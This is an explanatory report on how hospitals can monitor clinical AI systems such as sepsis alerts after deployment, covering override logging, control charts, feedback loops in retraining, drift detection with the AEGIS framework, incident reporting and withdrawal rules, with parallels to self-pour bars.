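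The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary recommendations in September 2025. These cover subjects including local testing, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems.

No published study appears to show that any of these standards or methods reduces harm to patients. A trial could test this by introducing stricter checks at hospitals in random order and comparing patient outcomes. Comparing only reported incidents would be misleading, because a hospital that takes safety seriously may report more of them.

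A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A hospital can reduce the risk of similar mistakes by giving its safety case to someone who had no part in buying the system and asking them to look for reasons not to use it.

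## Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

A safety case relies mostly on tests done before launch, and conditions change afterwards. Experienced staff leave, new equipment arrives and the vendor updates the software. The employer therefore needs to keep checking the system and decide in advance under what conditions to switch it off.

### What to record

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that a hospital could keep for every recommendation. It contains the patient's condition, the system's advice, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, what they did instead, and what later happened to the patient. The hospital should add the software version and the alert threshold, because otherwise an update could look like a change in staff behaviour.

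The reason for an override helps identify the remedy. The table applies Singh and colleagues' five types of override to a sepsis ward.

| Type | Example | What may need fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The nurse sees a dialysis catheter that is missing from the record | The system's inputs |
| Judgement | The doctor has the same data but thinks heart failure explains them | The model or its threshold |
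| Workflow | Nobody is free to draw blood for an hour | Staffing |
| Protocol | Another hospital rule forbids the action | The conflicting rules |
| Capability | A new nurse does not feel able to give the treatment safely | Training or supervision |

Few nurses will tick a box admitting that they lacked confidence, so managers may have to infer which overrides were made for this reason from patterns, such as new staff overriding one kind of advice far more often than experienced staff do.

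The form also has to be quick. Singh and colleagues recommend one or two clicks, because even ten seconds is too long for someone who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital where doctors had the option to rate any of the system's reports on medical images. Over 13 weeks they left 638 ratings, 78.1% of them positive, but these covered only 14.9% of the reports. Doctors who left no rating may have been satisfied, or they may have ignored the report. Because a negative rating opened a questionnaire, busy doctors also had a reason not to leave one.

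Employers should keep these records long enough to investigate a late complaint. Ontario's 30-day minimum retention period for self-pour records could end before an injured customer finds a lawyer.

### Finding the cases that the system missed

An override log covers only cases in which the system gave advice. If a sepsis score stays low while a patient develops sepsis, clinicians have no advice to accept or reject, and the patient may appear in the records as an ordinary transfer to intensive care.

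A hospital can look for patients with sepsis whom the system missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose it treats 4,000 patients a month and the system flags 400. Reviewers read 200 of the other 3,600 records and find two patients with sepsis, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or roughly 4 to 130 missed patients a month. If reviewers find 24 cases in 2,400 records over a year, the range narrows to about 23 to 54 a month. Reviewing 200 records a month at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours.

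Reviewers can find missed cases faster by searching for patients who went to intensive care or received a sepsis diagnosis without an alert. This helps them learn which cases the system misses, but they cannot use it to estimate how often that happens, because some patients with sepsis recover or die without a diagnosis. The hospital also needs a separate review to estimate that rate.

The hospital should also audit a random sample of alerts that staff accepted, because the log doesn't show whether a nurse followed a right alert or a wrong one. Reviewers should decide what the patient needed before they see what the system advised.

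A self-pour bar can do something similar by having a trained observer assess randomly chosen customers at the taps, or by repeating the actors' visits every few months.

### Reading a control chart

A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that show how much it would normally vary by chance. For an override rate, the usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average:

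limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual override rate and n is the number of alerts in the month. If staff usually override 12% of 400 alerts, the standard deviation is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or 1.6 percentage points, and the limits are about 7% and 17%. Staff would normally override about 48 alerts, and a month with 28 or fewer overrides, or 68 or more, would call for an investigation.

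If nothing has changed, only about three months in a thousand will fall outside the limits. Limits that keep false alarms this rare also make the chart slow to show a modest change. If the true rate fell to 9%, each month would have only about a one-in-ten chance of falling below the lower limit. Many charts therefore also flag eight months in a row on the same side of the average. The formula assumes that overrides are independent. If two nurses make most of them, the rate could drop sharply when both are on holiday.

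If overrides fall to 26 in a month, or 6.5%, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped questioning it. The table gives invented figures for both possibilities.

| | Usual month | Better alerts | More deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that advised the wrong action | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong alerts that staff overrode | 42 | 21 | 23 |
| Right alerts that staff overrode | 6 | 5 | 3 |
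| Override rate | 12% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Wrong alerts that staff followed | 18 | 9 | 37 |

The last two columns have the same override rate, but staff follow four times as many wrong alerts in one as in the other. An audit of 100 accepted alerts would find about two wrong ones if the alerts had improved, and about ten if staff had become more deferential.

There is no correct override rate to aim for. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They suggest tracking experienced and inexperienced staff separately, since a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be assessing them.

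### The feedback trap

Singh and colleagues also want to use overrides to retrain the system. This can go wrong if the software treats every override as evidence that its advice was bad. In their example, 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to manage it. Software that gave every doctor's decision equal weight would learn to stop recommending a useful drug.

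Their solution is to give more weight to doctors with more skill in that area:

weight = β₀ + β₁ × κ

κ is the doctor's estimated skill, from 0 to 1, and the two β values set how much skill counts. Suppose β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 0.9. If the 35 doctors who decline have a skill of 0.2, each has a weight of 0.28, or 9.8 in total. If the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, each has a weight of 0.91, or 13.7 in total. The weighted responses now favour the drug. This is a simplification, because the full method uses the weights in a statistical model of doctors' preferences.

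Skill is hard to measure. The software estimates it partly from how well its own model predicts a doctor's choices, so a doctor who is right to disagree with the model can look unskilled and lose influence. Singh and colleagues would check the retrained model against patients' outcomes, which should catch some of these mistakes. They acknowledge that the weighting would reinforce any bad habit that skilled doctors share.

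When software stops showing a recommendation, it also stops getting feedback on it. Suppose it recommends a cardiology referral for 100 patients a month, 20 of whom need one. Doctors reject most of the referrals, including some of the necessary ones, and the software learns to stop suggesting them. Doctors can then no longer accept or override the advice, so the software receives no new evidence that it was sometimes right. The override rate falls and the system appears to be improving, but the 20 patients a month who need a referral may not get one.

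Singh and colleagues recommend checking the system against clinical guidelines, tracking what it has stopped recommending, and periodically bringing back suppressed recommendations to test them on validation cases. A hospital could also keep showing the referral advice for a random tenth of those patients. This group would include about two patients a month who needed a referral, and the doctor could still reject the advice.

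The same problem can arise with software that never learns from overrides if managers adjust it by hand. If a hospital mutes a type of alert because nurses usually dismiss it, staff can no longer tell from the log when that alert would have been right.

So far this is a proposal. Singh and colleagues, at an organisation called Altitude, developed it during one live deployment. They report no test results and say validation is under way. The trap follows from how such a system learns, but nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

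### Drift and the AEGIS framework

Drift is a change in cases, equipment or practice that alters a system's performance after testing. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as slightly higher blood pressure readings from new monitors. Concept drift is a change in what the same inputs indicate. For example, a raised temperature might become a weaker sign of sepsis if doctors started treating infections earlier.

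Farhad Abtahi, a researcher at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are locked after approval and do not learn from new data. The manufacturer has to retrain the software to keep it current, and a new version can introduce new faults.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) presents a framework that assesses separately whether a new version is fit for release and whether the current version is still safe. The framework tests each new version on a fixed set of patients and checks the current version on each batch of new patients. It starts with the most serious check and makes one of four decisions about the new version. The table uses the sepsis thresholds from a March preprint by Afdideh and colleagues.

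| Decision | Condition in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity or specificity is near its minimum, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | 30–70% of monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on new patients falls below 65% or well below its result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. Under these thresholds, a shift in 80% of the inputs would not by itself lead to conditional approval or an alarm, which looks like a gap.

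The researchers tested AEGIS on public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital and reserved 4,067 for the fixed set. They trained 11 versions of a simple sepsis model.

| Version | Data added | Sensitivity | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Real patients from the same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half the batch from a second hospital | 80.9% | Conditional approval | No |
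| 7 | Same hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with distorted readings | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Same hospital | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

Version 10 produced the most dangerous combination, with the current version at risk and no safe new version to replace it.

The researchers designed the last five batches to trigger particular decisions, so the results show mainly that the rules work as written. Even so, AEGIS's approval of version 8 is questionable, because that version was slightly less sensitive than version 7, which had gone to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues say that a simpler set of rules would have sent version 8 to review as well. The full system postpones the comparison with the first approved version when the alarm is sounding, which is when a hospital might reasonably want more scrutiny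 of a new version.

A second test, which used real differences between two hospitals, is more informative. AEGIS compared the distribution of each of 34 inputs in a batch with that input's usual distribution at the first hospital. Its drift score was the share of inputs that differed significantly. The researchers drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital.

| Patients in batch | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches detected |
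|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0% |
| 200 | 27% | 11% |
| 500 | 40% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital caused a false alarm at the 30% threshold. But the score rises with batch size even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, because larger samples make small differences statistically significant. A threshold that suits a large hospital could therefore miss the same drift at a small one. A unit with 50 new patients a month would need ten months to collect a batch of 500.

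The researchers also applied AEGIS to software that outlines brain tumours on scans. The fixed set contained scans taken after treatment, and the researchers gradually added scans from before surgery to the training data. The software's overlap score on the fixed set peaked at 0.742 out of 1 with version 7, and AEGIS rejected the next five versions because they scored lower. Version 11 scored 0.707 on the fixed set but 0.931 on the new scans. Rejecting it makes sense for a hospital that mostly scans patients after treatment, but might be a mistake for one that mostly scans them before surgery.

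Afdideh and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They tested AEGIS on historical data rather than in a working hospital, and did not measure how much staff time it would need. The drift score detects only covariate shift. To detect concept drift, a hospital has to compare the system's outputs with what happened to patients, which is another reason to keep auditing.

### What incident reports miss

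Routine monitoring can reveal a pattern, while an incident report can explain how one case went wrong. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, as *Incident 1374* (2026). The entry relies on a single press report and lists the developer of the sepsis alert as unknown. It gives the date as 17 February 2026, the day Scientific American published the story, because nobody has given a date for the event. Hart said it happened a few years earlier, so a count of incidents by year would put it in the wrong year.

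The entry's automatic classification lists the cause as a lack of capability or robustness in the AI. That may be wrong too, since the alert could have been correct. The case is in the database only because a nurse told a journalist about it. A count of such entries cannot show how often alerts endanger patients, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many alerts caused no trouble.

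American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and staff can report other problems through the FDA's MedWatch programme. Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about medical devices, including software. Reporting a near miss such as Hart's would usually be voluntary. Scheduling software such as Timpani probably falls outside the American scheme, because Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a device.

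These schemes are also poor at detecting gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports to the FDA about 823 AI devices, which found that drift does not count as a reportable event. If a sepsis model's sensitivity fell from 60% to 50%, it would miss ten more of every 100 patients with sepsis, but no single case would show that the model had changed.

Bar customers can complain to the liquor regulator about service to drunk people. These complaints are about the licensee, so they may not mention the self-service tap or ordering app. Regulators could ask how the drunk person ordered and whether staff saw them before they were served. The answers would show whether particular systems keep appearing in complaints.

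Hospital staff need a way to report problems without fear of blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes adapting the meetings in which doctors review deaths and complications. Staff from several professions would examine errors and near misses, including those where the AI's role is plausible but uncertain. Each review would end with a corrective action, a person responsible for it, a deadline and a follow-up plan. In Hart's case, reviewers could have checked what the alert was based on, what the protocol said about dialysis, and why the charge nurse kept insisting.

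Regulators are starting to ask for more monitoring. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published 44 recommendations from an independent commission. The recommendations include continuous monitoring after approval, power to withdraw approval from products that stop working well, and penalties for developers, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Notícias Manhã's *Reino Unido monitora dispositivos médicos com inteligência artificial* reports that the agency has decided to adopt all 44 and expects to publish a draft plan this year and the full plan in spring 2027.

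Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reported in 2025 that the United States had no federal framework for monitoring clinical AI in use. The Coalition for Health AI was planning a registry where health systems would publish results using shared measures. Small hospitals would benefit most, because they could learn about a fault from a larger hospital long before their own audits had enough cases to reveal it.

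### Writing a withdrawal rule

A regulator may take months to remove a product from the market, so each employer needs its own rule for switching a system off. If UC Davis had written such a rule before launching the BioButton, which has since been withdrawn, staff would have known what results it had to achieve to stay in use.

The table outlines such a rule for a sepsis alert and for a self-pour bar. The numbers are examples, and each employer should set its own based on its own tests.

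| | Sepsis alert | Self-pour taps |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at once | A patient receives fluids without the required bedside check, or data stop reaching the system | A card keeps working past its limit |
| Review within a week | More than 5% of audited accepted alerts advised the wrong action | Staff serve more than three of 30 actors who appear drunk |
| Who can pause it | The senior nurse on duty | The duty manager |
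| Who can restart it | The clinical safety officer | The licensee, after a repeat test |
| Fallback | Nurses screen patients by hand | Bartenders pour every drink |

The person who can pause the system must be on site whenever it is in use, including overnight. A manager who bought the system or whose budget depends on it should not decide whether to restart it. An unusual month on the control chart should lead to an investigation, not an automatic withdrawal, because the alerts may have improved.

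Withdrawal can also cause harm, since some patients may depend on true alerts about problems that nurses would otherwise miss. The hospital can often withdraw only the dangerous part. If nurses are giving fluids to the wrong patients, it can cancel the standing order for fluids and let the alert keep calling a nurse to the bedside. If the score has become less reliable only in intensive care, the hospital can switch it off there.

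The fallback needs staff. Screening 100 patients by hand twice a day, at three minutes per screening, takes ten hours of nursing time a day. Mount Sinai's laboratory would need about 40 more nursing hours a month if it withdrew its telephone agent, according to its director's figures. An employer that has already cut those hours may keep a faulty system running because it has nobody to do the work. A self-pour bar without enough bartenders may have to close some of its tables. Employers should therefore name the staff who would cover and budget for their pay.

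Staff also need practice, because they can lose skills they rarely use. A hospital could run a simulated shift without the alert every few months and measure how long nurses take to recognise sepsis. A bar could close its taps on a quiet evening and serve every drink from the counter. If staff do badly, the employer should retrain them or add people before relying on the fallback.
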